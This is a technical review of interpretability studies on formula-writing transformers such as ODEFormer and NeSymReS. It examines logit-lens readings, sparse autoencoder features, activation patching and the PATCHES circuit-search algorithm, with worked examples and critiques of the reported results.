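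The project also concludes that "logit 389" alone carries most of the information about the sign, because it becomes more active from layer 6, where + first appears. This claim is weaker because the researchers saw no immediate difference between their plots for + and −, and a number that is the same for both signs can't distinguish them.

It isn't clear what 389 refers to. It could be the score of one token in a vocabulary of more than 10,000, or one of the 512 coordinates of the decoder's vectors. If it is a coordinate, it may be one of the outliers that Belrose and colleagues describe in language models, a few coordinates with very high variance that are spread unevenly across layers. Removing an outlier can drastically damage a model's performance, so deleting coordinate 389 would prove little. A better test would swap its value between a growing and a decaying run and check that only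 the sign changes. Swapping the other 511 coordinates instead would test whether 389 alone determines the sign.

### Why constants stay uncertain

At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual output, so the uncertainty about the constant is real. The researchers' explanation is that the constants are of order 10⁻⁴ and small changes barely affect the expression. Replacing 5000 with 5001 in the example does change the coefficient by only 0.0001, but ODEFormer's training loss does not reward near misses. If the correct token is 5000, probability placed on 5001 lowers the loss no more than probability placed on 9999.

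A better explanation is that neighbouring constants produce almost the same data. For 100 evenly spaced points from a system decaying at a rate of 0.5, with 5 per cent noise, fitting a straight line to log x gives the rate with a typical error of about 0.002, or 19 steps of the mantissa. Even an ideal solver could then give the most likely mantissa a probability of only about 2 per cent. The sign is much easier to determine, because no plausible amount of noise would make this decay look like growth.

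Noiseless data would determine the rate to well within one step. If the constant is still uncertain with such data, the cause must be in the network. The network may lack the necessary precision, or it may have learned from noisy training data to spread its probability.

### What the optimiser supplies

Kamienny and colleagues compared four versions on 10,000 formulas to measure how much of the final precision comes from the network and how much from BFGS. A prediction counts as accurate at a tolerance of 0.001 if its relative error is at most 0.1 per cent on at least 95 per cent of new points.

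| Version | R² | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.01 | Accuracy at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton model with BFGS | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| End-to-end model, no BFGS | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| End-to-end model, BFGS from random starts | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| End-to-end model, BFGS from the model's constants | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

Without BFGS, about half of the formulas are accurate to within 10 per cent, but only 9 per cent meet the strictest tolerance. Starting BFGS from the network's constants raises the second figure to 29 per cent, so the optimiser supplies most of the fine precision. But BFGS depends on the network for a good start. When it starts from random constants, only 19 per cent of formulas meet the strictest tolerance, and the average R² is worse than without optimisation.

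One example shows why the network's initial constants matter. The target was sin(10x)·exp(0.1y), and the network predicted sin(9.9x)·exp(0.1y). Starting from those constants, BFGS found the exact formula. When it started from random constants, it ended at −sin(0.095x)·exp(0.27y), which has the right form but almost no oscillation. BFGS only moves downhill, and the error of a sine has many separate valleys as its frequency changes, so the network's estimate had to be close enough to 10 for BFGS to start in the right valley.

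The end-to-end model extracts useful numerical information from the data, but a precise constant in the final formula isn't evidence that the network computed it precisely, since BFGS may have refined it. The network's estimates are also fragile; at high noise, the model without BFGS did worse than the skeleton model. With NeSymReS, van Breda and Acar recovered 42.9 per cent of 1,000 formulas with constants, and BFGS accounted for more than half of that.

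### What beam search adds

Beam search helps NeSymReS only a little. Van Breda and Acar tested the model with 32 beams on 10,000 formulas without constants. Most of the 6,125 correct answers appeared in the first three beams, and almost none appeared after the fifteenth.

In ODEFormer, d'Ascoli and colleagues found that using more beams improved the fit to the observed trajectory but hardly changed the fit from a new starting point, which they consider a much better test of whether the equation is right. The final choice depends only on R² for the observed data, so extra beams mainly seem to supply more equations that happen to fit that one curve.

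When one beam in ODEFormer finishes before the others, it emits add or another end marker, then repeats the mantissa 1010 until the rest are done. An add at this point doesn't mean that the network was about to write another term. The training formulas stop at the end marker, so the network has presumably never learned what should follow it, and the decoding code may also contribute to these tokens. It is best to exclude these positions when averaging lens results over beams.

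Each beam is a separate run of the same decoder on a different unfinished formula, and no beam can attend to another's activations, so the use of beams isn't evidence that the network searches internally. The project's probe for an R² score showed little sign of a search within a single run.

The change from + to − between layers 6 and 8 does not by itself show that ODEFormer searched by trying one sign and rejecting it, because the top token normally changes when layers add information gradually. Gupta and colleagues found that during ordinary text prediction in Pythia-6.9B, later layers replaced about 80 per cent of the frequent tokens that ranked first at the first layer. To show that ODEFormer had tried +, researchers would need to find the consequences of + in its activations, such as a predicted rise, and show that a mismatch with the data caused the change to −.

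## What sparse autoencoders find

Probes and the logit lens could both miss patterns that nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the transformer's activations into parts, without researchers having to choose the quantities in advance. Researchers then try to work out what each part represents.

### More properties than dimensions

A single coordinate of a network's activations often responds to many different properties of the input, as Google PAIR, a research group at Google, explains. A large value in coordinate 7, say, doesn't necessarily mean that the data oscillates. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more properties than they have dimensions by giving each property a direction and letting the directions overlap. A 512-dimensional space has room for at most 512 perpendicular directions, but for many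 more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes little confusion as long as few properties are present at once.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) writes an activation as y = Wz, where z lists the strength of every property and each column of W is one property's direction. With more properties than dimensions, infinitely many z fit the same y. But if most entries of z are zero, a method that looks for a sparse solution can often recover the right one. For a million possible properties, with 100 present at once, nonlinear methods need about 920 dimensions, while linear methods need about 20,000. A linear probe can therefore miss a property even if the network stores it as a single direction.

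A formula-writing transformer may not need superposition, since 512 dimensions are easily enough to give each of a dozen or so operators a separate direction. The network would run out of dimensions only if it also represented much more, such as each operator's place in the formula, the variable it applies to and thousands of possible constants.

### Splitting one activation into two features

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation h and computes

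z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d.

The first line is the encoder. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the resulting list z, called the code, usually has several times as many entries as h. The second line is the decoder, which tries to rebuild h. Column k of W_d is the direction of feature k, and zₖ is the strength with which that feature is active. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ zₖ,

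where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises large codes, and λ sets the balance. Researchers usually fix the length of each column at 1. Otherwise, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the columns, without setting any code to zero.

A small example has a two-dimensional activation h = (1.5, 0.866), three features and zero biases. The feature names sin, + and exp are only illustrative.

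| Feature | Direction in the decoder | Encoder weights | Before ReLU | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin | (1, 0) | (1, 0.577) | 2 | 2 |
| + | (−0.5, 0.866) | (0, 1.155) | 1 | 1 |
| exp | (−0.5, −0.866) | (−1, −0.577) | −2 | 0 |

The decoder adds 2·(1, 0) and 1·(−0.5, 0.866) to recover (1.5, 0.866). The activation splits into a sin part of strength 2 and a + part of strength 1, although neither coordinate alone is enough to determine both strengths. The three directions add up to zero, so other codes, such as (3, 2, 1), produce the same vector as (2, 1, 0). The penalty favours (2, 1, 0) because its entries add up to 3, compared with 6 for (3, 2, 1).

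A top-k autoencoder keeps the k largest codes and sets the others to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty. With k = 2, it would give the same answer here. However, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, features outside the top k receive no training signal. The training program therefore periodically adds an extra loss for reconstructing the activation using only "dead" features, which haven't been in the top k for a while.

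To name a feature, researchers examine the inputs on which it is most active. With numerical data, they can also calculate how closely its activity follows a known quantity, such as the slope. Neither step shows that the network uses the feature. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) points out that the autoencoder's loss depends only on one layer's activations, not on what later layers do with them.

Testing whether the network uses a feature requires a form of activation patching. Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution, zₖdₖ, from the activation h, where dₖ is the feature's direction, while steering adds more of dₖ. The remaining layers then run as usual. In the example, ablating the sin feature leaves (−0.5, 0.866). If the feature is named correctly, the model should become less likely to write sin, and the rest of the formula should stay much the same.

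### The ODEFormer features

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Via Learning Differential Equations*, Slepukhin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on ODEFormer's residual stream and MLP activations. They seem to have covered only the encoder, since they say they have not yet studied the attention layers or the decoder. Some features were active only for certain families of equations, but they found no general rule for these features.

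Features of this kind would not be surprising, since linear probes could already tell exponential equations from hyperbolic ones. But some could also appear by chance. If a feature is active on a random tenth of all trajectories, whatever the equation, and a researcher tries ten trajectories from each of two families, there is a 45 per cent chance that the feature is active for one family and never for the other. With 100 trajectories from each, the chance falls below 0.01 per cent. The project's report does not give the number of trajectories tested, and one of its features is numbered 971, so there were many features in which such a coincidence could occur.

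The other results were mostly negative. When the researchers plotted the most active features along trajectories, they saw no clear patterns and nothing that corresponded to a derivative. Plotting the features with t-SNE also showed no grouping by equation, time, activation strength or dynamical properties.

The most active features, including 971, 786 and 595, stayed the same when the researchers changed a system's parameters or switched to a different type of system. Slepukhin and colleagues suggest that these features may capture fundamental properties shared by many equations. Another possible explanation is ODEFormer's preprocessing, which gives every trajectory the same time range and starting value. All activations therefore probably have a good deal in common, and an autoencoder needs some features to reconstruct that common part. Those features would rank at the top when sorted by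 strength. Subtracting the average activation before training would show whether the features still appear.

The project also tested the features causally by changing the residual and MLP activations. ODEFormer's solutions remained stable even after severe changes, which the researchers took as a sign that the important processing may happen in attention layers or in the decoder. But attention heads read from and add to the residual stream, and the decoder receives the data only through the encoder's final vectors, so if the changes had removed the information about the trajectory, the equation would have had to change. More likely, they left most of that information intact, for example because several features carry the same information.

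Choosing the best of 50 candidate equations could also hide damage from an ablation. If a fifth of the candidates are good, a sample of 50 almost always contains a good one. If the ablation halves that share, the sample still contains one 99.5 per cent of the time, so the final equation may look unaffected. Measuring the probability of each token would be a far more sensitive test.

The team released its modified copy of ODEFormer as *odefinterp* on PyPI, the public Python package repository, along with an interactive tool for exploring features. It planned to interpret the family-specific features further, but no later results seem to have appeared.

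### A forecasting transformer with little to untangle

Sparse autoencoders may suit numerical networks less well than language models. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, tested this on PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts time series. A single-layer version with a width of only 16 to 128 performed about as well as the published three-layer model on several standard datasets, but worse on others, such as road traffic. Yıldırım then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations inside the single-layer model's MLP block, with 0.5, 1 or 4 times as many features as the block has dimensions.

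If those activations held many properties in superposition, a larger autoencoder should separate more of them and preserve more of what the model needs. When Yıldırım replaced the activations with their reconstructions, the forecasting results for the largest and smallest autoencoders differed on average by only 0.214 per cent. Amplifying the ten most active features fivefold moved the forecasts by about 0.031, on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Up to 66 per cent of features were dead on the road traffic data, but no more than 7 per cent were on the other seven datasets, so Yıldırım's statement that large parts of the bigger autoencoders stayed inactive is true only for road traffic.

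This is decent evidence that a small forecaster can do without superposition, at least in its MLP block. It is weaker evidence about ODEFormer, because each PatchTST model learned a single dataset, whereas d'Ascoli and colleagues trained ODEFormer on a wide variety of random equations. Autoencoders seem to find more in larger models trained on many kinds of data. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) trained top-k autoencoders with 8,192 features per layer on a forecasting transformer with 710 million parameters, and Yıldırım counts it among the studies that recovered interpretable features. But *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics* reported results more like the ODEFormer project's. It examined over 20,000 features in Walrus, a model of fluids and other continuous materials. Some groups of features played similar roles across simulations, but only intermittently, and they didn't match standard physical decompositions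 well.

### Features in networks that solve physical equations

In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied networks that each learn the solution of one partial differential equation. The networks, which are not transformers, take a position x and a time t, pass them through five layers of 128 units, and output the solution u. The study used three networks for each of six equations and three autoencoders for each network. Each autoencoder had 512 features.

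Patil and colleagues correlated the features with quantities such as the solution's gradient. They calculated these quantities from independent reference solutions, because the network's own output is a weighted sum of the activations and would correlate with them automatically. The best correlation for each equation was between 0.69 and 0.95. They then ablated the best-matching features and measured how localised the effect was by finding the smallest share of the domain that contained 80 per cent of it. For comparison, they did the same with a sparse dictionary that has no ReLU and with principal component analysis (PCA), which splits activations into perpendicular directions of greatest variance.

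| Equation | Autoencoder | Sparse dictionary without ReLU | PCA | Best-matching feature minus controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.165 | 0.278 | 0.700 | −0.025 |
| Burgers | 0.374 | 0.341 | 0.585 | +0.005 |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.476 | 0.412 | 0.576 | +0.043 |
| Slow convection | 0.366 | 0.423 | 0.546 | +0.049 |
| Fast convection | 0.373 | 0.292 | 0.745 | +0.125 |
| Schrödinger | 0.179 | 0.312 | 0.406 | −0.013 |

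The autoencoder's features had more localised effects than PCA's directions for all six equations, but the simpler dictionary's effects were even more localised for three of them. The last column compares each best-matching feature with ten others of similar average activity. A negative number means the best-matching feature had the more localised effect, which happened for only two equations. Patil and colleagues treat the positive numbers as an advantage, contrary to their own definition.

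The ablations also add less causal evidence than they seem to. The output is a weighted sum of the activations, so removing feature k changes u by zₖ times a constant, and the map of the effect must have the same shape as the map of the feature's activity. But in ODEFormer, an ablated activation passes through further nonlinear layers, so the effect is not known in advance.

The highest correlation, 0.95, was between a feature and x − 30t in the networks for fast convection, whose solutions were about 95 per cent wrong. That quantity determines the true solution, but it is also just a weighted sum of the network's two inputs. A feature can evidently match a meaningful quantity even when the network fails at its task.

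Autoencoders trained on the same network from different random starts also found different features. After pairing the features as well as possible, Patil and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.35, and only 1 to 2 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.7. By a rough calculation, random directions in 128 dimensions would average about 0.25 after the same pairing. If ODEFormer's autoencoders are similarly unstable, a feature like 971 may not appear in a second training run.

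### New combinations of operators

Formulas are combinations of operators, so a feature for sin is useful only if it works whatever else the formula contains. This can fail in the small example if the autoencoder trains on formulas that combine sin with + or exp with +, but never sin with exp. The encoder weights for sin and exp in the table give the right codes for all these formulas, though the weights for + are exact only when it appears with sin. But the weights for sin and exp are exact opposites, so at most one of the two codes can be above zero. For a new formula with sin at strength 2 and exp at strength 1, the activation is (1.5, −0.866), and the encoder gives sin a code of 1 instead of 2 and exp a code of 0 instead of 1.

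Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that this is a general weakness of sparse autoencoders. They generated artificial activations from known properties, withheld certain combinations of properties during training, and tested on those combinations. In each test, they used the autoencoder's codes to predict whether the strength of one property exceeded 0.5. The codes offered no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations, and more training data didn't help.

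Their remedy is to drop the fixed encoder and solve a separate optimisation problem for each activation, to find a sparse z that makes Wz close to y. In the example, this would recover roughly 2 for sin and 1 for exp. With the true directions, the method was about 97 per cent accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 properties. With the directions the autoencoders had learned, it barely helped, because many of those directions were wrong.

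The sparsity penalty can cause the autoencoder to learn wrong directions. If sin and + always occurred together with equal strength, the autoencoder could replace them with one feature in the direction (0.5, 0.866), the sum of their two directions. It would then use a single code of 1 instead of two, which halves the penalty. Someone who looked at the inputs that activate this feature might well name it "sin".

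Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore also learn the directions differently, by alternating between solving for the codes and adjusting W. With up to 500 properties, their method reached 92 per cent accuracy on new combinations, against 83 per cent for the linear probe. With 10,000, it too failed to find the right directions. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, the method averaged 95.8 per cent on eight text-classification tasks, compared with 94.6 for a top-k autoencoder and 95.6 for a linear probe. Those tasks didn't involve new combinations, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in ordinary text. With formulas, a researcher can withhold a combination by leaving out, for example, every expression that contains both sin and exp.

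### Controls for a formula-writing model

NeSymReS would be a convenient model for a better study. Van Breda and Acar chose it because its weights are public and its code is well documented. An autoencoder could also be trained on the ten pooled vectors in the design by Biggio and colleagues, since all information from the data passes through them to reach the formula.

As with probes, researchers should run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model. Yıldırım cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that autoencoders extract seemingly interpretable features even from transformers with random weights. Comparing datasets that differ in only one operator would help narrow down a feature's meaning. If a supposed sin feature is equally active after cos replaces sin at the same input points, it may represent oscillation, or just values between −1 and 1. Researchers should also train several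 autoencoders from different random starts and focus on the features that recur.

The natural measure for the causal test is the probability that the decoder gives to sin at the right place in the formula, before beam search or BFGS can hide a change. Ablating the sin feature should lower this probability more than ablating other features of similar strength, and should leave the probabilities of unrelated tokens mostly unchanged. Conversely, for data from x1 + x2, steering by adding the sin feature should make the decoder more likely to write sin after the tokens + and x1.

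Patil and colleagues ablated a feature by subtracting it from the original activation, which is the cleaner method. *Dissecting Chronos* instead sets the feature's code to zero and puts the decoded activation back into the model, which also introduces the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The second method needs another run with the unaltered reconstruction for comparison.

Finally, researchers could train the autoencoder without formulas that contain both sin and exp, although NeSymReS has seen such formulas. If the autoencoder's sin feature then did not activate on these formulas, the transformer might still represent sin in them. Training a linear probe for sin on the same restricted set would show whether the autoencoder generalizes to the combination better than the probe does.

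## How to find the components that produce an operator

Ablating a single feature or head can show that a network needs it, but producing sin may depend on dozens of components working together. Van Breda and Acar therefore looked for circuits in NeSymReS's encoder, which are sets of components that are enough to make the decoder produce a given operator when all the others are patched. The formula x1 + sin(x2), with sin as the target token, illustrates their method.

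### Patching at the third token

In prefix notation, the formula x1 + sin(x2) is +, x1, sin, x2. The unaltered model generates + and x1. For the third token, the program overwrites the activations of chosen encoder components and records the decoder's ranking of sin among the possible next tokens. Since + and x1 are already fixed, the patch can only affect the choice of the third token.

The encoder has 117 candidate components. Each of its six blocks has 18 (eight heads and an MLP block in each of two attention steps), and the pooling stage adds nine. This total fits the percentages van Breda and Acar give for their smallest circuit (47 components, or 40 per cent) and their largest (91 components, or 78 per cent). Their count of six layers evidently excludes the pooling stage.

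Patching the components one at a time would be quick, but it can miss redundancy, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If sin requires two heads at once, patching either breaks the behaviour, but if either head is enough, patching one changes nothing and both look irrelevant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) met this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small chooses the correct one of two names to complete a sentence. When they disabled all the main heads that copy the name to the output, the model's score fell by only 5 per cent because backup heads took over.

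### Three replacement values

Van Breda and Acar compared three ways to choose the new activation. The last column gives the share of sine expressions for which sin was still among the decoder's top three tokens after they patched every component.

| Replacement | Source of the new activation | Information removed | Information left | sin in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average over 1,000 training equations | Whatever varies between equations | Whatever most equations share | 0.00 |
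| Resample | Average over versions of the same equation with other operators, such as x1 + exp(x2) | Whatever sets sin apart from unrelated operators | The sum, the variables and the place of the operator | 0.24 |
| Single swap | The same equation with the closest related operator, x1 + cos(x2) | The difference between sin and cos | Almost everything, including the oscillation | 0.70 |

The mean depends heavily on the reference set. As Wang and colleagues point out, averaging removes information that varies across the set and preserves whatever is constant. If all 1,000 equations contained a sine, the mean would still carry information about it. Additions and multiplications are so common in NeSymReS's training data that the mean also preserved information about + and ×. For these operators, the search returned circuits with no components, which van Breda and Acar excluded as trivial.

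An average activation may also be unlike any that the network produces on real data. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) cites this objection and the concern that mean patching affects performance unpredictably, but reports that mean patching gives much more complete circuits than patching with activations from another input.

For each equation, the program makes a new resample patch by replacing sin with each alternative operator, except closely related ones, and averaging the resulting activations. The patched encoder still carries evidence that some function of x2 is added to x1, which may be why sin stays in the top three about a quarter of the time.

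The single swap changes the least, because cos(x2) is sin(x2) shifted by π/2. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend this method, which they call symmetric token replacement, because the patched activations come from a realistic input. Van Breda and Acar caution against using it without a check, since sin remains in the top three for 70 per cent of expressions.

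That figure partly reflects the measure. The decoder ranked sin first for 73 per cent of expressions before the swap and for none afterwards. With every component swapped, the decoder is in effect reading data from x1 + cos(x2), for which sin is a plausible second choice. Sin can therefore stay among the top three tokens even though the swap has removed the preference for it over cos. Zhang and Nanda prefer to measure the logit difference, here the score of sin minus the score of cos, which would register the change. The swap is therefore suited to finding the components that distinguish sin from cos, while the mean is better for finding everything the decoder needs to write sin at all.

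The choice of replacement value can change the details of a circuit and, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), even reverse the ranking of circuit discovery methods.

### The test expressions

The search uses 100 of the 500 expressions for each operator, and the other 400 test whether the circuit generalises. The sine set leaves out formulas with cos. Because the sets contain only formulas that the model gets right, the circuits may not explain its failures.

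Sin ranks first for only 73 per cent of the formulas that the model gets right. Beam search can recover the whole expression even if sin ranks second or third at the step where it belongs. Van Breda and Acar therefore measure top-k accuracy, the share of expressions for which the target is among the k highest-ranked tokens, for k = 1, 2 and 3. The unaltered model's top-3 accuracy is 1.00.

### Searching with PATCHES

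There are 2¹¹⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁵, possible sets of components, far too many to try. Van Breda and Acar's search algorithm, PATCHES, tries about 10,000 of them:

1. It represents a candidate circuit as a vector of 117 numbers between 0 and 1, one per component. A component is outside the circuit if its number is above 0.5.
2. It draws 40 such vectors from a multivariate normal distribution, with all the numbers starting around 0.5.
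3. For each vector, it patches the components outside the circuit, runs the 100 discovery expressions and calculates a fitness score.
4. It uses the best-scoring vectors to update the distribution.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for 250 generations.
6. It takes the best circuit and tries to remove any component that the behaviour doesn't need.

Van Breda and Acar call the numbers exclusion probabilities, but the program applies a fixed cutoff instead of sampling. It excludes components with numbers above 0.5 and keeps those below. The numbers start near 0.5, so small changes can move components in or out, which makes the first generation varied.

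The sampling and updating come from an existing optimiser, CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy). As Hansen (2016) explains in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, each new vector follows

x ~ m + σ · N(0, V),

where m is the mean of the distribution, σ the step size and V the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together. After each generation, m moves to a weighted average of the best vectors. Only their ranking determines which vectors count as best, so the method needs no gradient. This suits a problem in which components are either in or out.

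The covariance matrix is useful when components depend on each other. Suppose either of two heads can supply the evidence for an oscillation. The smallest good circuits then contain just one of them, so in the best vectors a high number for one head tends to go with a low number for the other. CMA-ES can record this as a negative covariance and sample more circuits that contain only one of the two heads. PATCHES doesn't use the covariance matrix for the first ten generations, to keep the early candidates diverse.

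### One fitness calculation

The fitness of a circuit C, for which lower is better, is

F(C) = |C| + 100 · Σᵢ max(0, Tᵢ − Sᵢ(C)).

Here |C| is the number of components, Sᵢ(C) is the circuit's score on measure i, and Tᵢ is the threshold for that measure. A circuit that meets every threshold is penalized only for its size.

On the 100 discovery expressions for sin, the full model's top-1, top-2 and top-3 accuracies are 0.65, 0.78 and 1.00. Van Breda and Acar allow a circuit's accuracy to fall up to 0.10 below the full model's, which would make the thresholds 0.55, 0.68 and 0.90. Several of their circuits have a top-3 accuracy of exactly 0.90 on the discovery set, which is consistent with the search using these thresholds. The table compares the sine circuit they found with two invented candidates.

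| Circuit | Components | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 | Penalty | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by PATCHES | 57 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0 | 57 |
| Invented A | 50 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 13 | 63 |
| Invented B | 55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1 | 56 |

Candidate A misses the thresholds by 0.05, 0.02 and 0.06. These add up to 0.13, so the penalty is 13 and the fitness is 50 + 13 = 63. A therefore ranks below the 57-component circuit, even though A is smaller.

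Candidate B shows a weakness in the formula. It misses the top-3 threshold by 0.01, for a penalty of one point, but it scores better than the circuit that meets every threshold because it has two fewer components. With 100 expressions, one more failure on one measure is penalized exactly as much as one more component, so the search can settle on a circuit slightly below the thresholds. This may have happened with the swap to cos, where the final 69-component circuit had a top-2 accuracy of 0.67 on the discovery set. A larger penalty constant would make the search less likely to choose such circuits.

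### Removing components in order

The traditional alternative, iterative patching, starts with the whole model and removes components one by one. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) used a version of it in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* to study how GPT-2 small continues sequences such as "1 2 3". Their program sweeps from the last layer to the first, patching one component at a time while keeping earlier removals in place, and checks the score after each patch. If the score stays above a threshold (80 per cent of the original in their main experiments), the program removes the component permanently; otherwise, it restores it. The program then sweeps from the first layer to the last, and keeps alternating until a sweep removes nothing.

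The order in which the program tests components matters because it never restores one it has removed. Suppose head A can do alone what heads B and C can only do together. If the program tests A first, B and C maintain the score, so it removes A. It then can't remove either B or C, and it keeps two heads when one would have been enough. PATCHES can find the smaller set because it samples whole sets, some of which contain A without B or C.

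PATCHES uses the same sweeps in its final step, but van Breda and Acar say these rarely make a circuit smaller. For sin, with mean patching and accuracy as the measure, the order in which components were removed did little harm. Iterative patching from the full model found a circuit of 56 components, while PATCHES found one of 57.

### Three criteria for a circuit

Let M be the full model, M(C) the model with only the circuit C active, and M(−C) the model with C patched out. M(C − i) is M(C) without component i. Aₖ is top-k accuracy, and L is the average normalised logit score of the target token. Van Breda and Acar define each criterion once for accuracy and once for logits.

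**Faithfulness** means that the circuit reproduces the behaviour of the full model:

|Aₖ(M(C)) − Aₖ(M)| ≤ 0.10 for every k, or L(M) − L(M(C)) ≤ 0.10.

**Completeness** means that the behaviour fails without the circuit:

Aₖ(M(−C)) ≤ 0.25 for every k, or L(M(−C)) ≤ 0.25.

**Minimality** means that no component in the circuit is redundant:

|Aₖ(M) − Aₖ(M(C − i))| ≥ 0.10 for every k and i, or L(M) − L(M(C − i)) ≥ 0.10 for every i.

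They chose the thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25 empirically. The fixed limit for completeness is hard to meet when the replacement itself leaves much of the behaviour intact. After the swap to cos, sin stays in the top three for 70 per cent of expressions even with all 117 components patched, so patching out a circuit could hardly bring that figure below 25 per cent. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) avoids this by measuring completeness relative to the score of the fully patched model. By that standard, the sine circuit for the swap does well, because patching it out also gives 70 per cent.

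The accuracy version of minimality is stricter than the search requires. If removing a head lowers only top-1 accuracy below its threshold, the circuit isn't faithful without that head, so the pruning step should keep it. But the definition would count the head as redundant because it requires a drop for every k. Van Breda and Acar don't report separate minimality scores because, they say, PATCHES enforces minimality.

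Wang and colleagues use a much stricter definition of completeness. They require the circuit and the full model to behave alike after any subset of the circuit is removed, whereas van Breda and Acar only remove the whole circuit. For example, a circuit might consist of heads S and A, while a backup head B outside it can replace A but also needs S. Patching out S and A stops the model from writing sin, so the circuit passes van Breda and Acar's test without B. If only A is removed, the full model still works through S and B, but the circuit fails. Wang and colleagues' test would therefore reveal the missing head. Their own 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small reached 87 per cent of the model's performance, but removing some subsets made the circuit and the model differ by up to 87 per cent of the original score.

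None of the three criteria tests whether the circuit responds to the data. Every expression in the sine set contains a sine, so a set of components that pushed the decoder towards sin on any input could meet all three. An easy control would be to activate only the sine circuit on data from x1 + exp(x2) and see whether the decoder still ranks sin highly.

### The sine circuit

On the 400 held-out expressions, PATCHES found a circuit of 57 components, just under half of the encoder, using mean patching and measuring accuracy.

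| Components active | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 | Logit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 117 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Only the 57 in the circuit | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Only the 60 outside it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second row shows that the replacement works, since replacing every activation with its average removes sin from the top three entirely. With only the circuit active, all three accuracies are within 0.04 of the full model's, so the circuit is faithful by the accuracy definition. Patching it out makes the decoder fail on every expression, so it is also complete. The search never used these 400 expressions, so the circuit's success isn't just overfitting to the discovery set.

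However, the circuit fails the logit version of faithfulness because its logit score is 0.19 below the full model's, almost twice the permitted gap. The decoder still ranks sin highly, but by a smaller margin. The other 60 components therefore contribute to sin, even though the decoder can produce it without them. Van Breda and Acar prefer the accuracy measure because they want to explain the formulas that users see.

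The 57-component sine circuit is not the smallest that would do. A PATCHES search that used logit scores as the measure found a sine circuit of 52 components, with accuracies of 0.79, 0.83 and 1.00. This smaller circuit also meets the accuracy thresholds on the discovery set, so its fitness in the first search would have been 52, and that search evidently stopped short of the best solution. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "circuit non-uniqueness" for cases where two different circuits are both faithful on the same task, and sin in NeSymReS is an example. A head's absence from the 57-component circuit is therefore weak evidence that the full model doesn't use that head for sin.

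The completeness score of 0.00 also does not show how much each part of the circuit matters. Every circuit that van Breda and Acar found contains the MLP block of the pooling stage, the last stage before the decoder. If averaging that block alone stops the decoder from writing sin, almost any circuit that includes it would pass the completeness test. Testing random circuits of 57 components that all include this block would help check this. If most of them were complete but few were faithful, the evidence for the circuit would be its faithfulness.

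## What the operator circuits show

Van Breda and Acar used their search algorithm, PATCHES, to look for circuits for eight operators. They ran it separately on selected combinations of operator, replacement value and measure (top-k accuracy or logit score), and got 28 circuits. By their count, 13 are faithful, complete and minimal. The circuits range from 47 to 91 components, or 40 to 78 per cent of the 117 candidates.

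| Operator | Circuits found | Met all criteria | Components | Top-1, full model | Top-1, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | 2 | 0 | 57–67 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| × | 2 | 0 | 61–65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| power | 2 | 2 | 88–91 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| sin | 5 | 3 | 52–69 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| cos | 5 | 3 | 61–81 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| tan | 5 | 2 | 63–79 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| exp | 2 | 1 | 58–61 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| log | 5 | 2 | 47–84 | 0.31 | 0.66 |

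The last column gives the share of held-out expressions for which the decoder ranks the operator first when only the circuit is active. Each circuit is the one PATCHES found with accuracy as the measure, using resample patching for + and × and mean patching for the other operators.

These percentages are shares of the encoder, although Van Breda and Acar describe them as shares of the model. PATCHES never patched the decoder, so the circuits include none of the components that turn the encoder's ten vectors into a choice of token.

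### Which circuits pass, and why

Whether a circuit meets the criteria depends heavily on the replacement value. With mean patching, 11 of 12 circuits met them. With resample patching, only 2 of 12 did, and with the single swap (such as sin for cos), none of the four circuits did.

Part of this gap comes from the fixed limit for completeness, which addition and multiplication can't meet because + and × stay in the top three for at least 99 per cent of expressions even after resample patching of all 117 components. The logit scores are more informative. Patching every component lowers the score of + from 0.92 to 0.21, and patching only the 57-component circuit lowers it to 0.23. The circuit therefore accounts for nearly all of the drop that patching can cause, even though it fails the completeness limit.

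Other failures of faithfulness are real. The resample circuit for cos that PATCHES found with accuracy as the measure ranks cos first for 79 per cent of expressions, compared with 95 per cent for the full model. Neither resample circuit for tan is faithful.

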